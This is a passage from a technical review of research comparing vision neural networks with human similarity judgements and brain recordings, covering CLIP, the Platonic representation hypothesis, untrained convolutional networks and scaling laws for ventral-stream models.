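Training images also seemed to matter. Once the transformation had been fitted, networks trained on captioned pictures, or on a much larger labelled collection than ImageNet, agreed more with people than the other networks did. Without it, their advantage depended on the concept. Training on captioned pictures improved agreement about animals, but the same networks were among the worst on vehicles. Training on EcoSet, a collection designed to bring networks closer to human perception, produced less agreement than training on ImageNet.

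An odd-one-out score also may not show how detailed the agreement is. Three objects drawn at random from THINGS are seldom closely related, so a network can get many triplets right just by separating animals from tools. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, removed the names of the objects and used an algorithm to match human representations to network representations, using only the distances between objects within each set. If the two structures agree in detail, the algorithm should match the human representation of a dog to the network's representation of a dog. Networks of the CLIP type, which learn to give a picture and its caption similar representations, matched up to about 20% of the objects correctly. Self-supervised networks were at chance for single objects but above chance for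 broad categories. Takahashi and colleagues credit language with the finer detail, though they could test only five to eight networks of each type.

### When people use similarity to learn

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, compared 86 representations with people learning a hidden rule. In one task, 91 participants saw 120 pictures and gave each to one of two cartoon dinosaurs, finding out after every choice whether it was right. The rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was. In the other task, 82 participants chose between two pictures on each of 60 trials, and the same features determined the reward. No picture appeared twice, so participants could succeed only by generalising from earlier ones.

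To put a network through the same task, the researchers froze its representations and trained a simple linear model on top of them. Before trial *t*, the linear model had learned from the *t* − 1 earlier pictures and their correct answers. The researchers then measured how well its predictions accounted for the participant's actual choices, mistakes included:

*R*² = 1 − *L*model / *L*random

Here *L* is the negative log-likelihood of the choices, which is larger when a model gives them a lower probability. A score of 0 means the network predicts the choices no better than a random model.

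All but one of the representations beat chance. CLIP networks took the top seven places in the dinosaur task and the top six in the reward task. Larger vision networks predicted people's responses better (rank correlation 0.48), as did networks trained on more images (0.52). The result for size contradicts what Muttenthaler and colleagues found.

The odd-one-out test uses a network's representation as it is, whereas feedback in the learning task lets the linear model give more weight to the few units that matter, much as reweighting did for the edibility unit in the fruit example. A large network might therefore do well on the learning task because it has more usable features, even if its overall similarities are no closer to human ones. This can be only part of the explanation, because Muttenthaler and colleagues found no benefit of size after reweighting either. Demircan and colleagues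 suspect that harder tasks bring out the advantage of larger networks. They also warn that size, training data and objective vary together in their sample, which makes their effects hard to separate. The CLIP networks that did best were also trained on the most images, between 400 million and two billion.

One family of networks, all trained on the same 15 million captioned photographs, allows the effect of the objective to be separated from that of the data. At every network size, CLIP's objective gave better predictions than SimCLR's, and combining the two objectives gave the best predictions. So CLIP's success does not come only from its enormous collections of images. The comparison still isn't quite even, because captions contain information that altered copies of a picture lack.

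Scores on the learning tasks correlated only moderately (0.54) with odd-one-out scores, even though the tasks' hidden rules came from an analysis of the same odd-one-out judgements. The learning scores did not correlate with scores on a test in which people make fine distinctions between similar pictures. A network's rank for human-likeness therefore depends a good deal on which task people were given.

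### The Platonic representation hypothesis

These comparisons point to the objective and the data, but they do not explain why learning labels or captions should lead to human-like similarities. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general theory that networks trained with different objectives and data, even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and sentences are both partial records of the same events, and a network that learns enough about either should recover the structure behind them.

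Huh and colleagues suggest that several pressures push networks towards similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so broad training narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best option. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which rules out many needlessly complex ones. Evolution has shaped human vision for some of the same tasks in the same world, so on this theory networks should come to resemble people as well as one another. Architecture would mostly affect how efficiently a network converges.

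For one idealised kind of learner they derive what the shared representation would be. The learner has to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. If it does this perfectly, the product of two representations equals, up to a constant, a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

*K*(*a*, *b*) = log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ]

The numerator is the probability that *a* and *b* occur together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. For example, if red and orange each filled 10% of positions in a set of pictures, 1% of neighbouring pairs would be red and orange by chance. If the true figure were 3%, *K* would be log 3, or about 1.1, and the learner would represent the two colours as similar. If orange and an equally common blue made up only 0.5% of pairs, *K* would be about −0.7.

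Huh and colleagues did this with real pictures from CIFAR-10 and obtained an arrangement of colours that roughly resembled CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances match the differences people see. Language models trained only on text produced a similar arrangement. This is good evidence that some of the similarities people perceive can emerge from the statistics of the world, with nothing built in to favour them. However, trained networks did badly at matching human colour thresholds, which is harder than getting the broad layout of colours right. The derivation also assumes that each observation captures the underlying event completely, but a photograph of a house, for example, doesn't show its back wall.

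As evidence of convergence, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. They also compared vision networks with language models, using pictures and their captions. For each item, they found its ten nearest neighbours in each network and measured the fraction that the two lists shared. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision networks, but the highest score was only 0.16, or between one and two neighbours in ten. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01 on the 1,024 items, so the best pairs were well above chance but far from a common representation.

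Some of the reported convergence was an artefact of measurement. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that wider layers inflate many similarity scores even when two networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks also offer more pairs of layers to choose the best match from. To correct for both, they shuffled the items in one network, recorded the scores that arose by chance and counted only similarity beyond that level. The trend towards greater similarity in better networks then mostly disappeared from measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities. For one of them, linear CKA, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. As networks improve, they increasingly agree on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart things are. *Where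 Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, though vision and language networks still agree much less than two networks of the same kind.

The correction matters for human similarity judgements because most THINGS triplets contain three quite different objects. Choosing the odd one out therefore depends on comparing dissimilar objects, where Gröger and colleagues find little convergence. The weaker form of the theory could be true without predicting that better networks pick the same odd one out as people.

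### What networks have in common

Convergence among networks would explain their likeness to people only if they converge on something that people share. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) found that networks with varied architectures and tasks share a set of underlying dimensions, and that these shared dimensions best match human brain activity. To examine what such dimensions contain, Mahner and colleagues broke down the object similarities of each of 162 vision networks into 50 dimensions. Each object scores zero or more on each dimension, and each dimension has a universality score based on how often it reappears in other networks.

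The most universal dimensions mainly separate kinds of object. About 78% of the variation in the top tenth of dimensions lies between categories, while about 71% in the bottom tenth lies within them, in features such as texture, colour and viewpoint. Networks with more universal dimensions also matched human odd-one-out choices better (a correlation of 0.76) and predicted activity in monkey IT better (0.74). When Mahner and colleagues split each network's dimensions in half, the more universal half matched 42% of human choices and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

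They then looked for what makes a network's dimensions universal. Neither the number of weights nor ImageNet accuracy was reliably related to universality. Among 64 networks trained on the same ImageNet labels, including convolutional networks and transformers, architecture accounted for an estimated 7% of the variation, which was not statistically significant. Training on a much larger version of ImageNet made no difference. Seven CLIP networks trained on different web collections had unusually similar scores.

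Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor explains universality, but the evidence is uneven. Architecture could plausibly account for up to 29% of the variation, so a moderate effect remains possible. The conclusion is weaker still for the training objective. Two of the comparisons involved only nine and ten networks, and their estimated effects were large but not statistically significant. A third compared 23 ResNet-50s trained on the same pictures for different tasks, and the type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation. Networks trained to classify objects had the largest number of universal dimensions and those trained to remove noise had the fewest, although all 23 scored low compared with the rest of the 162 networks.

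These results support one part of the Platonic hypothesis, that different networks learn some of the same structure and that people share it. They fit less well with the idea that networks converge as they become more capable, since ImageNet accuracy predicts neither universality nor agreement with people. But ImageNet accuracy may be the wrong measure of capability, because it covers only one task and Huh and colleagues measured performance on many.

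Mahner and colleagues also found that universal dimensions contribute no more than idiosyncratic ones to a network's overall similarities. A network can therefore contain the dimensions that matter to people and still pick a different odd one out than people do.

The networks' similarities might come from the visual world, as Mahner and colleagues suggest, or from the people who build the networks. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that the networks they studied were mostly designed for tasks that humans find useful, and that the pictures they used show everyday objects. Huh and colleagues also note that researchers often aim for human-like performance, which could make networks converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

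### Different judgements, different layers

Studies of objects mostly use a network's last layers, but networks often agree best with people about distortions in earlier layers. Hernández-Cámara et al. (2024), in *Measuring Human-CLIP Alignment at Different Abstraction Levels*, tested every layer of CLIP's image network on three kinds of human judgement. They used TID2013 for distortions, THINGS for objects, and NIGHTS for a level in between, where all three pictures being compared show the same kind of thing but differ in layout, pose, lighting or number.

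| Images | What people judge | Where agreement rises |
|---|---|---|
| TID2013 | How damaged a copy looks | About 10% of the way through the network |
| NIGHTS | Which of two pictures is more like a third | About 30% |
| THINGS | Which of three objects is the odd one out | About 50% |

Hernández Cámara thinks this suggests that CLIP builds complex features from simple ones. The percentages show where agreement improves, which may not be where it is highest, but they do show that no single layer can represent how humanlike a network is overall.

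The order may explain why architecture seems to matter for distortions but not for object similarity. A network's design, such as the size of its filters or patches, largely determines how its early layers treat fine detail. In the last layers, training on the same labels may lead very different networks to group objects similarly. Judgements of distortion would then depend on the architecture and judgements of object similarity on the training objective. The puzzle-trained AlexNet fits this explanation well, since it fell behind the classifier on distortions only in its later layers.

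The CLIP study contains evidence against such a neat division. The size of the image patches, which is part of the architecture, affected agreement with humans more than any other factor tested at all three levels, including THINGS, and larger patches gave more human-like results. This is a small exception to the findings of Muttenthaler and colleagues, because only four versions of CLIP differed in patch size, image size or depth, but it concerns the same judgements for which they found no effect of architecture.

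Differences in training may also explain much of the contrast. Muttenthaler and colleagues held training fixed when they compared architectures, but many distortion studies did not. The early-stopped ResNets suggested that much of the apparent effect of depth on distortion judgements comes from training past the peak. Testing whether training explains the contrast would require training several architectures in the same way and scoring every layer on all three kinds of judgement as training proceeds. The CLIP study used all three kinds but only one family of architectures, while Muttenthaler and colleagues compared many architectures using only judgements about objects.

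## Networks that have never been trained

The most direct way to separate the effects of architecture and training is to test networks whose weights are still random. Training has not shaped their responses, so any likeness to human vision must come from the architecture or the method of comparison.

The method of comparison deserves some suspicion. Fitting an encoding model is itself a kind of training, even though the network's own weights stay random. Plain RSA involves no fitting, so the two methods can rank the same networks differently.

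### Trained and untrained networks against IT

*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain* (Truzzi and Cusack, 2020) compared two versions of AlexNet with responses in IT and concluded that the architecture contributed more to the match than the learned weights did. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) tested nine convolutional networks with between 8 and 201 layers, each in a trained and an untrained version, against fMRI recordings from 24 people who looked at 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. The untrained versions had random weights with the same mean and spread as the trained weights in the same layer, so they kept a faint trace of training in the overall strength of each layer's connections.

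Without any fitting, only five of the nine networks had a layer that matched IT better after training, even by a lenient statistical test. Untrained networks matched IT about equally well in all their layers, while trained ones matched it best between halfway and three quarters of the way through. This suggests that depth alone does not make later layers resemble IT.

Storrs and colleagues then let the features count in different proportions. They used 3,020 other photographs to find the 100 principal components of each layer, the directions along which its activity varies most. Each component *k* gives its own table of dissimilarities *D*⁽ᵏ⁾, and the fitted prediction is a weighted sum of these tables:

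*D̂*ᵢⱼ = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub> *D*⁽ᵏ⁾ᵢⱼ, with every *w*<sub>*k*</sub> ≥ 0

They chose the weights using one set of people and pictures and tested the prediction on different people and pictures. In a further fit, they combined the layers of each network.

On average, trained networks explained 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones, while fitting improved the match by 124%. Fitting also helped trained networks more than untrained ones, so random features are a poorer starting point for reweighting. Storrs and colleagues infer that learning to name objects gives a network features that matter in IT, but not in the same proportions as IT.

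After training and fitting, all nine architectures did about equally well in both V1 and IT. Architecture could still matter, because all nine are deep hierarchies of small local filters. Storrs and colleagues suspect that these shared features matter more than the differences between the networks. Testing that idea requires other kinds of networks.

### Widening an untrained network

Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner made such a comparison in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they built untrained convolutional networks, vision transformers and fully connected networks. In a fully connected network, every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, so the design doesn't reflect which parts of the image are next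 to each other. They enlarged the last layer in each type of network, adding orders of magnitude more random features.

The convolutional networks combined this expansion with spatial compression. Pooling shrinks a filter's map by replacing each block of neighbouring positions with a single number, while the number of filters grows from layer to layer. An early layer might have 64 maps of 56 by 56 positions, and a late one 10,000 maps of 7 by 7. The late layer keeps less information about where things are but detects many more kinds of pattern at each position.

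The researchers then fitted a linear map from each network's activity to brain responses. The monkey data were recordings from neurons in IT and in V4, an intermediate visual area. The human data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), a large set of fMRI recordings from people viewing photographs.

It may seem odd that adding random features should help at all. One reason lies in how the map works. In ridge regression, the penalised fit described earlier, the predicted response to a new image *x* can be written as

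*ŷ*(*x*) = Σᵢ αᵢ *f*(*x*) · *f*(*x*ᵢ)

where the *x*ᵢ are the images used for fitting, *f* gives the network's features, and the numbers αᵢ come from the fit. The features enter only through the products *f*(*x*) · *f*(*x*ᵢ), which measure how similarly the network represents two images. Each product adds up contributions from every feature. With a few hundred random features, accidents of the draw affect the total, but with a great many they largely average out, and what remains depends mainly on the architecture. A very wide random network is therefore a fairer test of its architecture than a narrow one.

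Untrained convolutional networks, transformers and fully connected networks all improved somewhat with width, but the convolutional networks improved far more. In monkey IT, some of them rivalled an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. In humans, the best of them came close to the trained AlexNet in early visual cortex and reached about 70% of its performance in higher areas. Transformers and fully connected networks remained well behind, even with the same number of features.

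Kazemian and colleagues also altered the convolutional networks to find out which parts of the design mattered. When they removed the rectifier, which sets negative values to zero, the network could compute only weighted sums. Performance dropped sharply, and extra width no longer helped. They also scrambled the positions of the pixels, so that each filter sampled scattered points instead of a small patch. The network had about as many weights as before, but its predictions got worse and it gained less from extra width.

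These controls show that the fitted map alone does not explain the match with the brain. The map could combine the features of transformers and damaged networks in the same way, but those networks still matched the brain less well. The number of features alone does not explain the match either, because a much smaller set of principal components predicted the brain responses nearly as well as the full set.

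Bonner argues that if massive training data were crucial, changes to the architecture alone could never produce brain-like systems. That is a good argument against the view that only massive training can produce a high encoding score, but the controls do not show that an untrained network already sees as people do. The complete system that predicts the brain includes a map trained on brain responses, and the random network alone does not indicate which of its thousands of features matter.

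A linear classifier using the untrained network's features was far worse at recognising types of scene than one using AlexNet's. A linear fit can therefore extract much of what early visual cortex represents from these features, but not what is needed to name a scene. This may partly explain the shortfall in higher human visual areas, where ScienceBlog suggests that meaning and feedback matter more, but it does not explain why the networks did so well in monkey IT. The monkey and human studies used different recording methods, so the contrast could reflect either the brains or the measurements.

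In their comment on the paper, Wang and Ponce write only that structure alone "can help to explain" the alignment between brains and models.

### What still has to be learned

Later work from Bonner's group suggests that part of a network can be fixed in advance while the rest is learned. A convolutional layer detects spatial patterns, such as edges, and combines the results from different filters. In *Spatial filters in neural network models of visual cortex*, Passi, Kazemian and Bonner (2024) separated these steps. They detected spatial patterns with wavelets, fixed filters that respond to patterns of a given size and orientation, and let the network learn only how to combine the results. This network rivalled a conventional trained network at predicting human brain responses to natural scenes.

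Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *Rapid unsupervised alignment with the natural image manifold*, compared three ways of setting the combinations of filter outputs. One network used random combinations, and another learned them through supervised training on ImageNet labels. In the third, each layer computed the principal components of its input over 100,000 photographs and used those as its weights, without labels or any error signal from later layers. On the human data, the principal components matched supervised training up to the intermediate layers, and random combinations did substantially worse. So the spatial filters can be built in, but the network benefits from learning which of their outputs tend to occur together in natural images. The random networks of Kazemian and colleagues may have partly compensated for not learning this by being very wide.

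Kuhn and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find architectures that match brain data without training. The search scored many designs on how well they matched the data, kept the best and varied them to produce the next generation. The winning convolutional networks, still with random weights, matched brain data better than trained classifiers did, both with regression and with RSA. RSA doesn't fit a mapping between network and brain, so a flexible mapping alone can't explain the result. The winners also had clear hierarchies, and those selected to match late visual areas became competitive classifiers once trained in the usual way.

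That is the best result so far for random weights, but the search used brain recordings to choose the architecture. The process resembles evolution more than engineering design, because information about the brain enters through selection among designs instead of through adjustment of weights. The result shows that an architecture can hold a good deal of brain-like structure, but leaves open whether anyone would arrive at that architecture without brain data.

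### The untrained network's lead at V1

A bolder claim is that training makes a network less like V1. *Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared four learning rules, the procedures that change a network's weights. Backpropagation, the standard rule, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. The other three are meant to be rules a brain could use. Feedback alignment sends the error back through fixed random connections, predictive coding adjusts each layer to predict the activity of the layer below, and spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) changes the connection between two neurons according to which fires first.

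Leutenegger compared networks with the same three convolutional layers. One was left untrained, and the others were trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Leutenegger then showed every network 720 THINGS photographs at 224 by 224 pixels and used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare each network's first layer with V1 in three people. The untrained network scored 0.076 and the one trained by backpropagation scored 0.034. A stricter analysis, which treated each person separately and left out pairs of pictures from the same scanner run, lowered the scores to 0.053 and 0.022. The paper's title originally called the result a match, but Leutenegger later changed the word to "exceed".

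These correlations are tiny. A rank correlation of 0.053 means that the network accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in the ranks. This is partly because the recordings were noisy. Each person saw each of the 720 pictures only once, and the lower bound of the noise ceiling was just 0.051. But *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026), a later paper on the same data, shows that this bound is easy to reach, since each picture's average brightness alone gave a correlation of 0.054.

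In a follow-up, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment*, Leutenegger (2026) measured the networks' likeness to V1 at eight points over 40 epochs to find when it was lost. After one epoch of backpropagation, the score fell from 0.102 to 0.011. With predictive coding and STDP, it fell by only 25% and 31%. Leutenegger concluded that learning rules without a global error signal preserve brain-like structure.

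This conclusion came from a programming fault. The networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its average and spread. During testing, a network should use the values stored in training, but for predictive coding and STDP the program recalculated them from the test pictures. Once the fault was fixed, predictive coding lost more than backpropagation (0.040 against 0.031). Predictive coding had changed the first-layer filters by only about 2%, so this loss probably came more from the stored averages than from anything the filters had learned.

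The next possible explanation for the untrained network's lead was image size. A three-by-three filter spans about 9% of the width of a 32-pixel picture but little more than 1% of a 224-pixel one, so the patterns it covers in large pictures are quite different from those in the small pictures used for training. When Leutenegger tested the networks at 32 pixels, the untrained network's lead vanished (−0.001). At 224 pixels it was 0.030, mainly because the trained network's score had fallen by half. The untrained network seemed to have led only because the test put the trained one at a disadvantage.

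However, a ResNet-50 and a transformer, both trained at 224 pixels, also matched V1 best at low resolution. The lead was just as big when Leutenegger shrank the photographs to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, so the extra detail in large pictures was not the cause.

### A shared pattern in the brain data

Leutenegger (November 2026) offered a better explanation in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, tracing the lead to a step in preparing the brain data. Some voxels respond more strongly than others to almost any picture, which gives all the response patterns a common profile. Researchers can subtract this profile before computing correlations, or leave it in.

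A made-up example with three voxels shows why subtracting the common profile matters. Let the common profile be (8, 4, 0). Picture A changes it by (1, −2, 1), and picture B by the opposite, (−1, 2, −1). With the profile subtracted, the two patterns have a correlation of −1 and are as dissimilar as they can be. With the profile left in, the patterns are (9, 2, 1) and (7, 6, −1). Their correlation is then 0.68, and the pictures seem rather alike because the shared profile masks most of each picture's own effect.

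The table gives the untrained network's RSA score minus the trained one's, for THINGS and for the eight people in NSD.

| Treatment of the brain responses | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Normalised over the whole experiment | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Normalised within each scanning session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

The original study had normalised over the whole experiment, which was not enough for THINGS because each person saw all 720 pictures in one session, and that session had its own profile. In NSD the pictures were spread over many sessions, so no such profile remained. Before loading the untreated NSD responses, Leutenegger predicted that they would produce the lead, and they did in all eight people.

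The reason the common profile favours the untrained network is subtler. Let *g*ᵢ be the cosine between the pattern for picture *i* and the average pattern. If two patterns are alike whenever both lie close to the average, their dissimilarities will follow

*A*ᵢⱼ = 2 − *g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ

The untreated NSD dissimilarities correlated at 0.88 with this formula, and the normalised ones at only 0.07. When *g* was calculated from the networks' own features, the untrained network's dissimilarities followed the formula more closely (0.56) than the trained one's (0.21). Yet the two networks were equally good at predicting which pictures had a high *g* in the brain. The untrained network scored higher because a common profile dominated its dissimilarities too, not because its features captured more of what drives V1. Once Leutenegger removed this structure from both the brain's and the networks' dissimilarities,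 the untrained network's lead in NSD fell from 0.116 to −0.009.

An encoding model avoids the problem because the map includes a constant for each voxel, which absorbs the profile. With ridge regression, the trained network did better than the untrained one in both datasets and in every person in NSD. However, in THINGS, though not in NSD, the untrained network still does slightly better with straight-line distance, which a common profile cannot affect. The networks in the regression were also small, but trained versions of six standard ImageNet architectures also did better than their untrained versions with correlation distance on the normalised NSD responses.

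None of this refutes Kazemian and colleagues. They used a fitted linear map, and their untrained networks approached AlexNet in early visual cortex without overtaking it. The regression results do suggest that matching a trained network closely there is not very hard. In one NSD comparison the trained network scored 0.395 and the untrained one 0.342, while two simple maps of local brightness and contrast reached 0.417. If such simple maps are enough to predict V1, the region is a weak test of what training contributes. The networks differed a little more consistently in object-selective cortex, where the trained network was ahead in both datasets, though again by very small margins.

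### Good brain scores, poor distortion judgements

In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a random network judged distortions only slightly better than pixel distance did. This is compatible with random networks predicting brain responses well, partly because of the measure and partly because of the task.

A random network may contain some features that respond to the damage people notice, but they are mixed with many that respond to changes people ignore. Perceptual distance cannot favour the useful features as an encoding model can. The random network in the distortion study was also much narrower than those Kazemian and colleagues built, so chance variation in its weights would have affected its distances more.

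The tasks also differ. To predict V1, a model has to distinguish one photograph from another, and brightness and contrast help a lot with that. In a distortion task, a person has to weigh one kind of damage against another. The older formula SSIM uses much the same information as the two simple maps, but it did no better than pixel distance on these distortions. Information that is enough for a good V1 score can therefore be nearly useless for judging damage.

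Simple learning without labels improves on random weights in both cases. The clustering network of Zhang and colleagues beat the random one on distortions, and the principal-component network of Passi and colleagues beat random combinations at predicting brain responses. Convolution seems to provide useful features for perception, and even crude statistics of natural images help to organize them.

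A direct test would be to score very wide random convolutional networks on human distortion judgements, before and after reweighting their features on a separate set of judgements. If reweighting brought them close to trained networks, their weakness would be how much weight each feature gets. Otherwise, they would lack the features that people rely on, and training would have to create them.

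## Experiments that change the images, the amount of training and the size of the network

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows how much training contributes, but not which part of training matters. Comparing ready-made networks seldom shows this either, because they differ in several ways at once. Researchers can statistically separate these differences only if their sample includes unusual combinations, such as small networks trained on huge numbers of images, which engineers have little reason to build.

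Training several networks from scratch, with only one factor varied, removes much of this uncertainty. If the networks differ more than two networks that differ only in their random starting weights, the factor caused the difference. The finding still holds only for the conditions tested, since an effect of network size measured with a million images may disappear with a billion. Some factors can't be varied alone. For example, replacing street scenes with pictures of cells changes the colours, variety and content at once.

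### One family of transformers

Raugel and colleagues trained eight variants of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer. Five differ in size, from 21 million to seven billion weights, and learned from 1.7 billion images drawn from public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet. The other three each have 300 million weights and followed the same training schedule, but each learned from 10 million images of a different kind: ordinary human-centred photographs, satellite pictures, or microscope pictures of cells.

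The brain data came from the eight people in NSD and from four people who viewed about 22,500 THINGS photographs during magnetoencephalography (MEG). MEG measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. It locates activity less precisely than fMRI but tracks how it changes over fractions of a second.

Besides the encoding score, Raugel and colleagues computed a spatial and a temporal score, which are both high if early layers of the network match early stages of vision and late layers match late ones. For the spatial score, they found the layer that best predicts each brain region and correlated its depth in the network with the region's distance from V1. For the temporal score, they correlated each layer's depth with the time when it best predicts the MEG signal.

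Training raised the average encoding score from about 0.03 to about 0.09. These values are low because they average over many voxels, and the best voxel reached 0.45. The spatial score rose to about 0.4 and the temporal score to 0.96. Both were negative before training, so the last layers of the random network best matched the earliest brain responses. Stacking layers therefore does not by itself make a transformer follow the brain's order of processing.

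Size had a much smaller effect than training. The encoding score was 0.096 for the Small network, 0.101 for Base, 0.105 for Large and 0.107 for Giant. Giant has about 50 times as many weights as Small but scored only 0.011 higher, whereas training added 0.06. The two sets of scores are probably not directly comparable, because the 0.09 appears to belong to the seven-billion-weight network, which would then match the brain less well than the smallest one. Size helped mostly in higher regions, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, and only slightly in V1 and V2.

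Although Raugel and colleagues describe size as a matter of architecture, all eight networks are transformers of the same family, so the experiment doesn't test whether another design, such as one with local filters, would have done better. It may also overstate what training contributes in general, because it starts from an untrained transformer. Kazemian and colleagues found that untrained transformers predict brain responses much worse than untrained convolutional networks of the same width, so a convolutional network might have had less to gain from training.

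Training on any of the three kinds of image improved the scores. Satellite and cell images were enough for a partial match with early visual areas, perhaps because edges and simple patterns occur in nearly all images. Human-centred photographs gave the best match in most regions, even in V1. Raugel and colleagues suggest that this is because human brains have experience of such scenes but not of satellite or cell images. However, the people in the scanner were looking at ordinary photographs, so the network trained on cells may have scored badly because it was tested on a kind of image absent from its training, not because its training differed from human experience. There was also only one network for each kind of image, so the comparison doesn't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

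The networks came to match different brain areas at different times. For each area, Raugel and colleagues found the "half time", the point in training at which the encoding score reached half its final value. The average half time across the brain was about 2% of the way through training, or some 800 million image presentations. V1 and V2 reached it earlier than the prefrontal areas, and the half time correlated at 0.91 with distance from V1. It also tended to be later in areas that expand more between infancy and adulthood (a correlation of 0.88), have thicker cortex (0.77) or contain less myelin, the insulation that speeds up nerve signals (−0.85).

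Raugel and colleagues propose that training might serve as a model of how the visual brain matures. The striking correlations with expansion, thickness and myelin are not independent evidence, because all three change together from sensory areas towards the front of the brain. Anything that appears late in training and matches frontal areas would correlate with all three. Raugel and colleagues also had no recordings from children, so they could not check whether children's brains acquire these representations in the same order.

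### Six hundred networks

Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) ran a much broader experiment in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, training more than 600 networks from scratch. These included ResNets, EfficientNets, ConvNeXts, vision transformers, AlexNet and CORnet-S. CORnet-S is modelled on the visual cortex and is recurrent, meaning that a layer's output feeds back into the network for further processing. They trained the networks on images from ImageNet or EcoSet, using anywhere from one image per category to the full collection.

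To measure neural agreement, they fitted linear maps from the networks to recordings from neurons in monkey V1, V2, V4 and IT. To measure behavioural agreement, they trained a simple classifier on each network's features and compared its confusions between objects with those of primates. They then fitted curves that relate agreement to *C*, the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations:

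neural agreement = 0.48 − 0.55 *C*<sup>−0.16</sup>

behavioural agreement = 1 − 1.4 *C*<sup>−0.06</sup>

As *C* grows, the last term in each formula shrinks towards zero, so neural agreement levels off at 0.48 while behavioural agreement approaches a perfect score of 1. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 31% of the remaining distance to the neural limit, but only about 13% of the distance to the behavioural one. The second formula implies that raising behavioural agreement from 0.5 to 0.9 would take several hundred billion times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the curves may not hold outside the range they tested. The formula is therefore better evidence that behavioural agreement was still rising within that range than that scale alone would make it perfect.

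Adding training images improved agreement more than adding weights did. Enlarging the networks alone would raise agreement to an estimated limit of 0.44, while enlarging the training set would raise it to 0.46 with ImageNet and 0.48 with EcoSet. Gokce and Schrimpf calculate that the best way to use ten times the computation is to train on about five times as many samples with twice as many weights.

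The kind of image mattered too, as it did in the experiment with DINOv3. Networks trained on Places-365, which contains only scenes, fell below the curve for networks trained on general collections, and training on handwritten digits hardly improved agreement. EcoSet's slight advantage over ImageNet does not extend to the odd-one-out task, where EcoSet networks had agreed less with people.

Architecture mattered most when the networks had little or no training. ResNets and EfficientNets matched the neural recordings fairly well even before training, whereas transformers and ConvNeXts started lower and needed more images to catch up. CORnet-S did especially well with few images. With the full training sets, the different families matched the recordings about equally well.

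Gokce and Schrimpf used the original developers' settings for ConvNeXts and transformers, so the families did not all have the same training recipe. This could have affected how fast those networks improved, but it can't explain a difference that existed before training. Convolution alone can't explain that difference either, because ConvNeXt is also a convolutional network, though it has several features taken from transformers. On this evidence, a suitable architecture reduces the training needed to reach a given level of neural agreement, but does little to raise the final level.

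*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the comparison to eight sets of brain data, three from monkeys and five from people recorded with fMRI, MEG or electrodes on the scalp (EEG). Agreement levelled off in all eight, and the architectures again converged. Twelve ready-made networks, some trained on as many as 2.2 billion images, followed the curves fitted to the smaller networks.

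The height of the plateau depends partly on the measurement. The factor with the largest effect was the amount of brain data used to fit the linear map, not a property of the networks. For four of the human datasets, the fitted curves for this factor approach a perfect score, and for NSD they level off at around 0.8. A limit such as 0.48 therefore does not mean that the network lacks half of what the brain represents, because some of that half may already be in the network in a form that a linear map fitted to so few examples does not capture.

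### Training images as an infant sees them

Training images can differ in subtler ways than photographs and microscope pictures do, as in Hernández Cámara's comparison of natural and underwater scenes. They can also change during training. A newborn's vision is blurred, faint and nearly colourless, and it sharpens over years, whereas a network is normally trained on sharp photographs from the start.

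In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference matters. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to degrade the training images, less and less as training went on. In one version, each pass through the images represented two months of life.

The procedure blurs each image according to the sharpness of vision at that age and mixes the colour version with a grey one. To imitate weak contrast sensitivity, it splits the image into striped patterns of different widths and directions, which together make up the picture, and deletes the faint ones. The threshold at age *t*, in months, is

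*T*<sub>*t*</sub> = *P*<sub>max</sub> β (1 − *C*<sub>*t*</sub>) / max(*t*/λ, 1)

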